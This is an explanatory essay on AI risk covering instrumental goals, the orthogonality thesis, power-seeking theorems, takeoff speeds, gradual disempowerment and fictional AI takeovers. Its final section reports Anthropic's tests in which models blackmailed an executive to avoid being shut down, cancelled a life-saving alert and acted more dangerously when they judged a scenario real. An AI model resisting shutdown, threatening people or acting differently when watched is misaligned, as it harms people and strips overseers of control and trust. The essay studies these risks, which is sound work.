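All five instrumental goals have exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not need to protect any particular computer, as long as a copy with the same goals survives somewhere. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has attached to a rock and no longer needs to swim. If an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may already have claimed everything worth having. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example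 of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would limit its growth.

An agent that cares only about a small part of the world may still have reasons to expand beyond it. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but gathers resources from the rest of the universe to build better defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers that could search for a proof.

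### Would a superintelligence know better?

Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also realise that paperclips aren't worth it. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The paperclip maximiser might understand that its makers wanted only a few boxes, but this wouldn't give it a reason to stop unless it cared about what they wanted.

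Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how far apart intelligence and good sense can be. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering as most people do, except when it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and would presumably schedule all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would follow, a machine could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational in this sense.

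The orthogonality thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more important limitation is that the thesis is only about which goals a superintelligence could have, not how likely it is to care about something like paperclips. Similarly, a person could devote their life to counting sand, but we shouldn't expect many people to do so.

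Bostrom also makes a claim about likelihood. He thinks it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. This seems reasonable if programmers write the goal into the machine, because "calculate more digits" is much easier to write down than "treat people well". It is less clear for systems that learn most of their behaviour from human writing, since they also learn a great deal about human values from it. In 2003 Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence friendliness as its single explicit top goal, because a machine with such a goal would have a reason to keep it.

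Neither of his theses requires the machine to hate anyone. A farmer who drains a marsh can kill thousands of frogs without any ill feeling towards them. In a well-known remark, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that an AI might neither love nor hate you but still have a use for your atoms. The theses don't require consciousness either, and Bostrom leaves open whether an artificial mind would have an inner life. Most films about dangerous AI give the machine hatred, consciousness or both, as with Skynet's self-awareness and Ultron's contempt.

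### A hundred paperclips

Asking an AI for a fixed number of paperclips would not necessarily be safe. Bostrom points out that even an agent whose goal was to make 32 could go on acquiring resources forever if doing so had no downside for it. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why.

Someone asks an agent for 100 paperclips. The agent makes them, counts them and is 99% sure that it has succeeded, although it may have miscounted or made a few faulty ones. Suppose that every further round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After n rounds, the probability that the order is correct is

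pₙ = 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

The last column of the table subtracts a cost of 0.001 per round, on a scale where a correct order is worth 1.

| Round of checks | Probability afterwards | Gain from this round | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – | – |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 | +0.008 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

An agent that maximises its probability of success, and ignores the resources it uses, always takes another step. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the agent values nothing else it could do with its time. When it has counted the paperclips often enough, it can build better scanners, then more computers to check the scanners' results, and then a wall to keep out thieves. Each step requires more resources than the last and makes success very slightly more likely.

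A satisficer with a threshold of 95% stops immediately, because it is already 99% sure. With a threshold of 99.5%, it does one round of checks and then stops. But the designers have to choose a sensible threshold, because at 99.9999999% the agent needs seven rounds. A threshold also doesn't restrict the agent's methods, so a satisficer could reach 95% by stealing a box of paperclips.

Adding a penalty for each round of checking can make even a maximiser stop. If the penalty is 0.001, the agent maximises pₙ − 0.001n. Only the first round is worthwhile, so the agent stops at 99.9%. With a penalty of 0.01 it never starts checking, and with a penalty of one billionth it stops after seven rounds.

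This solution works only if checking continues to take enough effort. Suppose instead that the agent gets better at checking, so the first round takes an effort of 0.001, the second 0.0001 and the third 0.00001. Each round's gain is then nine times the effort, and the agent never stops. Bostrom expects something similar with resources in space. If a superintelligence could build one self-copying probe, it would need to spend its own resources only once, because the probe's descendants would do the rest of the work. He therefore thinks expansion could continue indefinitely even if each addition was worth much less than the one before.

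The agent also considers only the downsides that its designers included. If they counted its own effort but not that of other machines, it might get other machines to do the checking. In his talk, Omohundro describes a similar trick, in which an AI designed to be averse to modifying itself builds a separate agent to run the modified program.

The original paperclip maximiser is harder to stop because its gains don't shrink. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the effort of making it subtracts half a unit, the ten-billionth is as worthwhile as the first.

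### Does rationality make an agent pursue goals?

The calculation assumes that the agent maximises something. Omohundro thinks advanced AIs will tend to do so, based on an argument from economics that agents with circular preferences waste resources. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will keep travelling in circles, spending money on every journey without ever improving her situation by her own standards, and a dishonest travel agent could exploit this.

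An agent avoids such traps if its preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, and the expected utility theorem shows that an agent that meets them behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity. For an action a, this quantity is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Omohundro argues that an AI able to modify itself would look for and fix inconsistencies in its preferences before anyone could exploit them. Researchers call this a coherence argument.

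Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence arguments don't show that an AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace explains this objection before replying to it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Nobody can exploit this robot, but it won't take over the world.

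The objection works because the theorem doesn't restrict what an agent can value. Grace gives the example of a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back because she wants the trip. An observer who looked only at her location would think the airline had cheated her, since she spent money to end up where she began. Similarly, an agent may care about a whole sequence of events instead of the state of the world at the end, and some agents of this kind would have little use for extra resources. Shah himself thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI, but for practical reasons unrelated to the theorem.

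Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. She also says that an agent may look consistent from the outside but not be consistent on the inside. She compares two couples, each sitting in a car. One couple is enjoying a quiet chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

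Grace gives the example of a shopping assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for something apparently no better than the $5 membership. If the assistant's aim was a good membership at a low price, and not this exact sequence of deals, then it and its builders have a reason to change how it behaves. Grace expects such changes to make the assistant less wasteful and more effective at pursuing its aims, and thinks they are very unlikely to turn it into a twitching robot.

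Shah is right about what the theorem proves, and Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. She notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that it may not affect systems that have no preferences. Coherence also doesn't reduce the number of things an agent cares about, because a utility function's single score can combine chess, draughts, the owner's privacy and many other concerns.

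### Weaker agents and separate services

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, Grace (2022) distinguishes two kinds of goal-directedness. A utility maximiser takes every effective opportunity to achieve its goal. A system of the weaker kind, which she calls a "pseudo-agent", tends to bring about a certain outcome in many circumstances but ignores some opportunities to do so. A keen gardener is a good human example of the weaker kind. She waters her roses, pulls up weeds and buys expensive compost, but has never considered taking control of the local reservoir to get more water.

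Grace argues that all real goal-directed systems will be pseudo-agents, because none will have the computing power to find the best action every time. That rules out a perfect paperclip maximiser but not a close approximation. A pseudo-agent that misses one opportunity in ten might still find a way to prevent its shutdown. The distinction therefore weakens the claim that any slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, but leaves open how close to a maximiser a dangerous system would have to be.

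The engineer Eric Drexler questions a different assumption, that superintelligence would be a single agent. In 2019 he proposed that advanced AI could instead be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a paperclip machine, another might estimate how many paperclips people will buy, and a third might inspect the finished product. Each would stop when its job was done, and none would have a reason to take over the steel industry. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could improve quickly and eventually outperform humans at almost everything.

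The usual reply is that competition would favour agents. A company whose managers must read and approve the output of twenty services will work more slowly than a rival that gives the whole job to one AI. The managers may also add little protection if the plans are too complicated to understand, because they would approve whatever the services recommended. Grace and Ngo both list the economic value of goal-directed behaviour as one reason to expect it in advanced AI.

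*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that the answer depends on how superintelligence arrives. An AI that improves itself explosively would probably become a utility maximiser. But if many pseudo-agents gradually develop their own successors in a large economy, customers' demand for trustworthy and reliable products may favour systems that are less like agents.

Competition seems likely to reward AI that can carry out long tasks without supervision. It is much less obvious that competition would reward AI with unlimited goals, since a customer who orders 100 paperclips doesn't want a supplier that keeps checking them for ever. The danger is that buyers would choose an AI for its results and discover too late what it would do to get them.

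### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to give the argument from instrumental goals a mathematical basis. Alexander Turner, Shah and three co-authors published the best-known theorems in 2021. They study a simplified world of states, in which actions lead from one state to another and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A state gives an agent more power, as they define it, if an agent starting there and following an optimal policy could do well on average across many reward functions.

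"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in worlds with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep more options open. In a toy example, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between three others. The reward depends only on the final state, and is 1 for one of the four states and 0 for the rest. In three of the four possible assignments, the agent has to stay on to get the 1. If staying on gave it a choice of a million final states instead of three, staying on would be the best choice in all but one of 1,000,001 cases.

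The proof assumes an agent that chooses perfectly in a world that fits the model, and no real system does. It also involves counting possible reward functions, but the share that favour staying on isn't the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown, because developers don't pick rewards at random. They could deliberately reward an agent for letting people switch it off, which is the one case in four where the agent in the toy example cooperates. A trained system also may not pursue the reward its developers used in training. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results in 2022 to many decision-makers that don't choose perfectly, but their argument still involves counting the goals such a system could have.

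"Power" in the theorems also means having options, which is much milder than controlling the world. An agent that waits at a junction in a maze because it can still go either way is seeking power in this sense. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges (*What power seeking theorems do not show*). The theorems support the intuition that options are useful for most purposes, but predicting what a real AI will do also requires evidence about the goals that training produces and the choices the system will have.

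### The paperclip maximiser as a game

*Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, turned Bostrom's thought experiment into popular entertainment. The player is the AI, and at first can do little except click a button that makes one paperclip. The player then sells the paperclips, sets their price, buys wire and machines, and earns the "trust" of humans, which lets the AI add processors and memory.

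The AI in the game cures cancer and brings about world peace to earn trust, which will help it make more paperclips. Bostrom gives a similar warning in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he says that an agent calculating the digits of pi might promote human welfare until it found a better way to get more digits. In the game, the AI's behaviour changes when the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones. Money and customers disappear from the screen, and the player starts turning the whole planet into paperclips. Self-copying probes then do the same to the rest of the universe.

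Some copies of the probes abandon the goal of making paperclips and become enemies the player has to fight. This illustrates why Bostrom's agent would try to protect its goals from change. The game has neither the hatred nor the dramatic awakening that drives so many films. Players can easily miss humanity's extinction because by then they are mostly thinking about the supply of wire.

Frank Lantz's game *Universal Paperclips* shows how absorbing a single rising number can be for a human player, though the player can get bored and quit. It isn't evidence of whether a real AI would pursue one goal without limit, because Lantz built the goal into the rules, just as Bostrom built it into his thought experiment.

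### What follows for the four dimensions

Resistance to correction has the strongest theoretical support of the four dimensions. Almost any goal that extends into the future, modest or grand, gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, though designers may be able to outweigh that reason.

The theory also supports the idea that a very capable agent would expand widely, but with more conditions. Resources are useful for most goals, so the agent could have reason to expand far beyond the area it cares about. Whether it does depends on how many resources expansion would take, on its rivals, and on whether it values anything that expansion would damage.

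The claim that an agent would never stop needs stronger assumptions. It holds if the agent values every additional paperclip equally, or if it maximises its certainty of having met its goal and further effort has almost no downside. A satisficer, which aims only for a good enough result, stops if its threshold is sensible. A maximiser also stops if the downside of continuing stays large enough.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but the coherence arguments and the theorems give no reason to think this is likely. An AI with a thousand goals would have much the same reasons to gather resources and stay switched on as an AI with one goal, and it could be just as dangerous if none of its goals were about people.

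## How fast do fictional AIs take over, and how fast might real AI progress be?

The arguments about instrumental goals include no timetable for a takeover, but in several of the best-known films the machine attacks within weeks of going online.

### From activation to control

Skynet's timetable in *Terminator 2* is the most exact. By the Terminator's own account, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, then becomes self-aware and attacks 25 days later, at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August (Kellman and Bahr, 2026, *'Skynet Day'*, Associated Press). The screenplay's opening narration, quoted in Cox (1997), *Terminator 2*, also puts the deaths of three billion people on 29 August. The 1984 film is vaguer, but its takeover sounds even faster. In a clip played on American public radio, Reese says that Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond" (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, *Cineplexity*).

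*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is harder to time because nobody in it mentions a date. According to a synopsis by the film site Horror Guys, the president announces the computer the day after its makers seal it in, and it detects its Soviet counterpart during his party. The first missiles fly soon after the two governments cut the link between the machines. The story then slows down. Colossus allows Forbin four nights a week with a colleague who is posing as his mistress, and the blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) describes several of these evenings before the computer's broadcast to the world. These evenings suggest that the story lasts weeks, though it could cover a longer period.

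Ultron wakes during a party at the Avengers' headquarters and attacks the guests the same night. It soon tries to obtain nuclear launch codes, but another program keeps changing them. The rest of the film seems to take place within days.

| Story | Switched on | First use of force | Control | Time from activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | No date | When the governments cut the link, apparently within days | Announces its rule in a worldwide broadcast | Probably weeks |
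| *Terminator 2* (1991) | 4 August 1997 | 29 August 1997 | Destroys most of civilisation on 29 August but never defeats the survivors | 25 days to the attack |
| *Age of Ultron* (2015) | No date | The same night | Never; the Avengers destroy it | Apparently days to its defeat |

Colossus and Skynet take over quickly largely because their builders gave each of them control of a nuclear arsenal from its first day. A much less intelligent machine with the same missiles could have threatened the same cities. Colossus also gives people very little time to obey. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the Soviets were already trying to restore the link but couldn't do it before a missile destroyed one of their oil complexes.

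The two machines also become more intelligent. When Colossus begins exchanging mathematics with Guardian, a scientist remarks that it has gone from multiplication tables to calculus "in less than an hour", according to Polster and Ross's *Colossus*. A few hours later, Forbin tells the president that science seems to be advancing hundreds of years within seconds. Calculus was nearly three centuries old in 1970, so learning it quickly is much less impressive than the new theory of gravitation that Forbin finds in the printout, but the audience has to take his word for that theory. As Sci-fi Interfaces observes, characters talk about the computer's intelligence far more than the film demonstrates it.

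In *Terminator 2*, Skynet "begins to learn at a geometric rate", which means its learning multiplies by the same factor in each period. Geometric growth can be slow, even though the phrase sounds explosive. Money in a savings account at 3% interest a year grows geometrically and takes more than 23 years to double. The audience can't tell how fast Skynet learns from the phrase alone, because it doesn't include the length of the period.

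### Why stories are in a hurry

A film lasts about two hours, so a machine that might launch its missiles tonight suits it better than one that might become a problem in 2060. A single villain and a deadline give the heroes someone to fight and a reason to do it themselves. If Skynet had taken ten years to become dangerous, the plot would probably have had to include elections, new defence secretaries, inquiries and rival companies.

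*Colossus* contains a small example of this pressure. The humans plan to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes, which would take three years. Colossus then orders them to point the missiles at other countries, and because this requires work on each missile, they can replace the triggers much sooner. The slower plan would probably have been safer for them but very difficult to film.

Speed also explains why institutions do so little in these stories. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a famous case of rapid international action. Governments signed it in September 1987, a little over two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Skynet's 25 days would give governments too little time to negotiate a similar agreement.

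In films, the machine usually attacks very quickly, but humans can survive the struggle that follows, because an immediate and complete victory for the machine would leave no heroes. Skynet takes less than a month to start its war but is still fighting in 2029, almost 32 years later. A superintelligence that could outplan everyone might win before most people knew there was a conflict.

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI, journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that some serious predictions, like the films, tend to feature a sudden turning point. He compares the moment when an AI reaches general intelligence with Neo taking the red pill in *The Matrix*. Real inventions rarely happen so suddenly. The Wright brothers worked for years before and after their first powered flight, and cutting-edge AI systems also take a long time to train.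 These examples give us good reason to doubt that one laboratory will produce a superintelligence in an afternoon. They are weaker evidence for a slow takeoff once AI systems do most of the laboratory's work, because the months and years they took reflect how fast humans work.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that AI might speed up its own development is older than any of these films. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought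 the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Stanley Kubrick later consulted him about computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Good's argument shows how a loop of self-improvement could begin, but not how fast it would run. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. A machine that is twice as good at research will still take longer to make its next discovery if that discovery is four times as difficult.

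In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected sudden change because of a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt through natural selection, which takes many generations, whereas people can imagine a problem and test solutions in their heads. Vinge thought that machines able to do this much faster than people would bring an equally large jump in speed. He also wrote that science fiction authors had been among the first affected, because they found they could no longer write plausibly about a future beyond such machines.

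Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the question of speed into a relation between two quantities:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each step of improvement takes. Suppose an AI has an intelligence score of 100, its engineers supply 20 units of effort a month, and each extra point takes 10 units. The score then rises by 2 points a month.

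Now suppose the AI takes over the research, and its effort grows in proportion to its score. By the time it reaches 200, it supplies 40 units a month. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

- If each point still takes 10 units, the AI gains 4 points a month. Its growth rate stays at 2%, and its score doubles about every three years.
- If each point now takes 20 units, the AI still gains only 2 points a month, and the extra intelligence hasn't made progress any faster.
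- If each point takes only 5 units, the AI gains 8 points a month, and if the same pattern continues it will gain 32 a month when it reaches 400.

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. He thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive. The effort going into improving the AI would rise sharply once the AI did most of that work itself, and the AI might also be easy to improve at that stage. For example, a system that had just learned to read well could quickly learn from whole libraries.

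His equation is compatible with any speed, so it is more a way to keep track of the factors involved than a forecast. People who accept it can still disagree completely about recalcitrance, which nobody had a good way of measuring in 2014.

### When slow is still fast

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth, which avoids having to measure intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come without the slower doubling as a warning.

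"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's slow takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years and might double again in only a year or two. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even at 10% a year, roughly China's rate during its fastest decades of growth, an economy takes a little over seven years to double. In Bostrom's terms, much of Christiano's slow takeoff would count as a moderate one.

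Under Christiano's definition, people who expect a slow takeoff may expect disruption sooner than those who expect a fast one, a consequence that is often missed. They expect AI to have very large effects before superintelligence arrives. Those effects would give society more warning, but would also cause upheaval themselves.

Christiano expects the slow version mainly because a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an extremely powerful one. Many companies will already be using the weaker system, so the stronger one will enter an economy that AI has already changed. The usual counterexample is human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and our brains are about three times as large, but only humans have built cities. A modest change in design apparently produced an enormous change in power. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't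 selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could remain undeveloped until it appeared almost by accident. AI companies are deliberately looking for useful abilities and will exploit even weak versions of them. This makes a sudden jump less likely but still possible, since companies can be slow to notice what their systems can do.

### A condition for acceleration

Researchers have since tried to estimate something like Bostrom's recalcitrance from data. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds gave a central estimate of about three years between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. The model includes investment, computer chips and software, all of which AI helps to improve as it automates more work.

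In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether progress could accelerate if AI systems did all the research needed to improve AI software, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the software again. A similar loop drives the plot of *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a forecast.

The result depends on a number called *r*. Each time the total research ever done on the software doubles, its capability doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles capability, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the improvements don't keep up with the growing difficulty of the research, and progress slows.

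A simple version of the model shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose total research doubles in the first 12 months. The second doubling requires twice as much new research as the first, because the total is now twice as large. If *r* is 2, the software has become four times as capable, so it does twice the work at four times the speed and finishes in 6 months. If *r* is 0.5, capability has risen by a factor of only 1.4, and the second doubling takes 17 months. In general,

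time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − *r*)

| Doubling of total research | Capability if *r* = 2 | Time taken | Capability if *r* = 0.5 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| First | 4 | 12 months | 1.4 | 12 months |
| Second | 16 | 6 months | 2 | 17 months |
| Third | 64 | 3 months | 2.8 | 24 months |
| Fourth | 256 | 1.5 months | 4 | 34 months |

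In the first case, the software becomes 256 times as capable in less than two years. The next doublings would take 0.75 months, 0.375 months and so on, so an infinite number of them would fit into the following six weeks. This is physically impossible because there is a limit to how efficiently chips can run programs, and *r* would have to fall as the software approached that limit. In the second case, the software continues to improve but needs more than seven years to become four times as capable. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

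Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing past growth in research effort with past gains in software efficiency. They concluded that it could well be above 1, although the data are poor. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Even the faster outcome would be slower than the transformation of Colossus, which seems to surpass human science overnight.

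The main objection is that researchers also need expensive chips to run experiments, and the model assumes that additional AI researchers can keep making progress with the same number of chips. Chips for experiments became much more plentiful during the years the data covers, so some of the progress credited to research effort may have come from the chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to test whether researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. One version of their analysis suggested that they largely could, while another suggested that they couldn't. Whether a software-only acceleration happens may depend on which version is right.

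### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

People who use AI at work are not very good at judging how much time it saves. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The programmers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and a follow-up suggested that newer ones probably did save time, though a fair comparison was difficult because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The first trial is still a reason to be cautious about any estimate based on what staff say.

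Faster programming also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project takes 55% of its original time, so the pace rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even an AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace. To make the whole project five times as fast, AI would have to speed up about nine-tenths of it tenfold.

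Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found no sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress due to AI. For now, that rules out the steepest part of the *r* = 2 example, but not a smaller acceleration. It also can't show what will happen when AI does nearly all the work, since the remaining people and experiments may be what limits progress.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was starting to happen across the industry. His claim is compatible with the company's finding about the loop's strength. A loop exists as soon as AI does useful work on its successor, but it may be too weak to change the overall pace very much, or *r* may be below 1. Both claims come from a company with a commercial interest in how people see its models, so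 outside measurements of the pace would be more useful than either.

The evidence so far is against a takeoff already under way over days or weeks. It is much less informative about the next few years, because the accelerating and fading cases in the table share the same first 12 months.

### Losing control without a takeover

A slow takeoff could still end badly. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Christiano describes a catastrophe in which humans lose control over several years, so gradually that nobody can point to the day it happened. AI is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but many important things are difficult to measure. If a police force asks an AI to reduce reported crime, the AI can do this more easily by discouraging reports than by preventing crimes. The same problem can arise when a company asks for higher profits or a government asks for better survey results.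 At first people notice the difference and correct it. As AI systems become more capable and the economy more complicated, the figures keep improving, but people understand less and less of what lies behind them.

The second half of Christiano's essay ends more violently. Training may produce some systems that seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it. They become part of power grids, armies and companies. Then a war or natural disaster causes several of them to fail or defect at once, and people can't recover. This is closer to the films, but the sudden collapse comes only after years of growing dependence on the machines.

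*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a scenario that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads only if people want to pass it on. If AI can replace people in all these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to do what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from a general strike. Rulers of countries that live on oil revenue are in a similar position, since they often depend less on the consent of taxpayers.

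The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need human workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more workers. Each decision might be reasonable for whoever makes it. A hospital that keeps slower human administrators spends money it could use on patients, and a country that refuses to automate its army may lose a war.

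The paper's critics can fairly ask why people wouldn't notice and stop this. People would still have votes, and if AI systems did what their users wanted, those systems could warn people and help them organise. This objection is strong where people have time and can act together, but weaker where restraint puts one company or country at a disadvantage, because each may understand the problem and still be afraid to go first. Climate change is a partly similar problem, and warnings from reliable experts have not been enough to stop it.

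Fiction also depicts gradual loss, and some examples are older than *R.U.R.* In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine provides food, air, music and conversation. Hardly anyone understands it as a whole, and many have begun to worship it. When the music develops strange noises and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain, then get used to it. The apparatus that repairs the Machine is also failing. Eventually everything stops, and people die because they depend on the Machine and have lost the knowledge of how it works, not because it wants to rule them.

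Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is closer to misalignment. Its robots have orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm, and they take the last order too far. They forbid driving, sport and sharp tools, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. By the end, the hero has nothing left to do except sit with his hands folded. The robots spread quickly and need no army, because most customers willingly sign over their property in exchange for the service and nobody can cancel it afterwards.

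*WALL·E* has the slowest timetable of all. The passengers leave a polluted Earth for a planned five-year cruise, and their descendants are still on board 700 years later. Comfort has made them helpless, without any battle. But the film also has a villain, the ship's autopilot, which is following a company executive's centuries-old secret order never to return to Earth. The captain has to struggle to his feet and switch it off, which gives the story a fight and a happy ending. The situation that Kulveit and Douglas describe would have no single machine to switch off.

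## Do present AI systems behave like the machines in the stories?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put AI models in roughly HAL's position by letting them find out that someone was about to shut them down. Many resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has since suggested that the models learned this behaviour partly from stories about machines like HAL.

### The blackmail tests

In the best-known experiment from the researchers' report, *Agentic Misalignment*, a model handled email for an invented company and had instructions to serve American interests. It read that the company's new leaders had other priorities and that Kyle, an executive, would soon wipe the model. It also read that Kyle was having an affair, though nobody suggested using this against him.

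Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers tested 16 models and found some harmful behaviour in models from every major developer they tested. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages of the report in which the researchers attribute the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and rule out confusion.

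*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this reasoning. The model writes that it could no longer serve American interests after a shutdown and that using the affair could count as blackmail, then goes ahead because the stakes are high. It expresses no fear of death or dislike of Kyle. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, much as it was for Omohundro's chess robot.

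Another of the 2025 tests is even closer to *2001*. In it, an executive is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

These settings were highly artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. Real inboxes rarely contain a shutdown notice, a guilty secret and a deadline together. The emails also suggested that a colleague had already tried honest persuasion and failed, leaving the model few choices except to accept the shutdown or threaten Kyle. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no similar case outside experiments. The tests show that models with a good deal of safety training would resort to blackmail in some circumstances, but they can't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

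Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The Jerusalem Post reports that other companies' models also behaved more dangerously when they took the situation to be real, and often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

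### Did the models learn it from stories?

Developers train a language model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text, including a lot of fiction, and post-training, in which it learns to act as a helpful assistant. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

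Headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) made this sound more settled than it was. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the behaviour largely to the pretrained model and to post-training that failed to discourage it, and doesn't mention evil AI. The technical post by Kutasov and colleagues names science fiction, but only as the "most likely" source of the model's expectations about how an AI behaves.

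The researchers ran a smaller version of Anthropic's post-training and found that misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so post-training probably wasn't causing the misalignment. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, which hadn't taught Claude how to behave when working alone with email and other tools.

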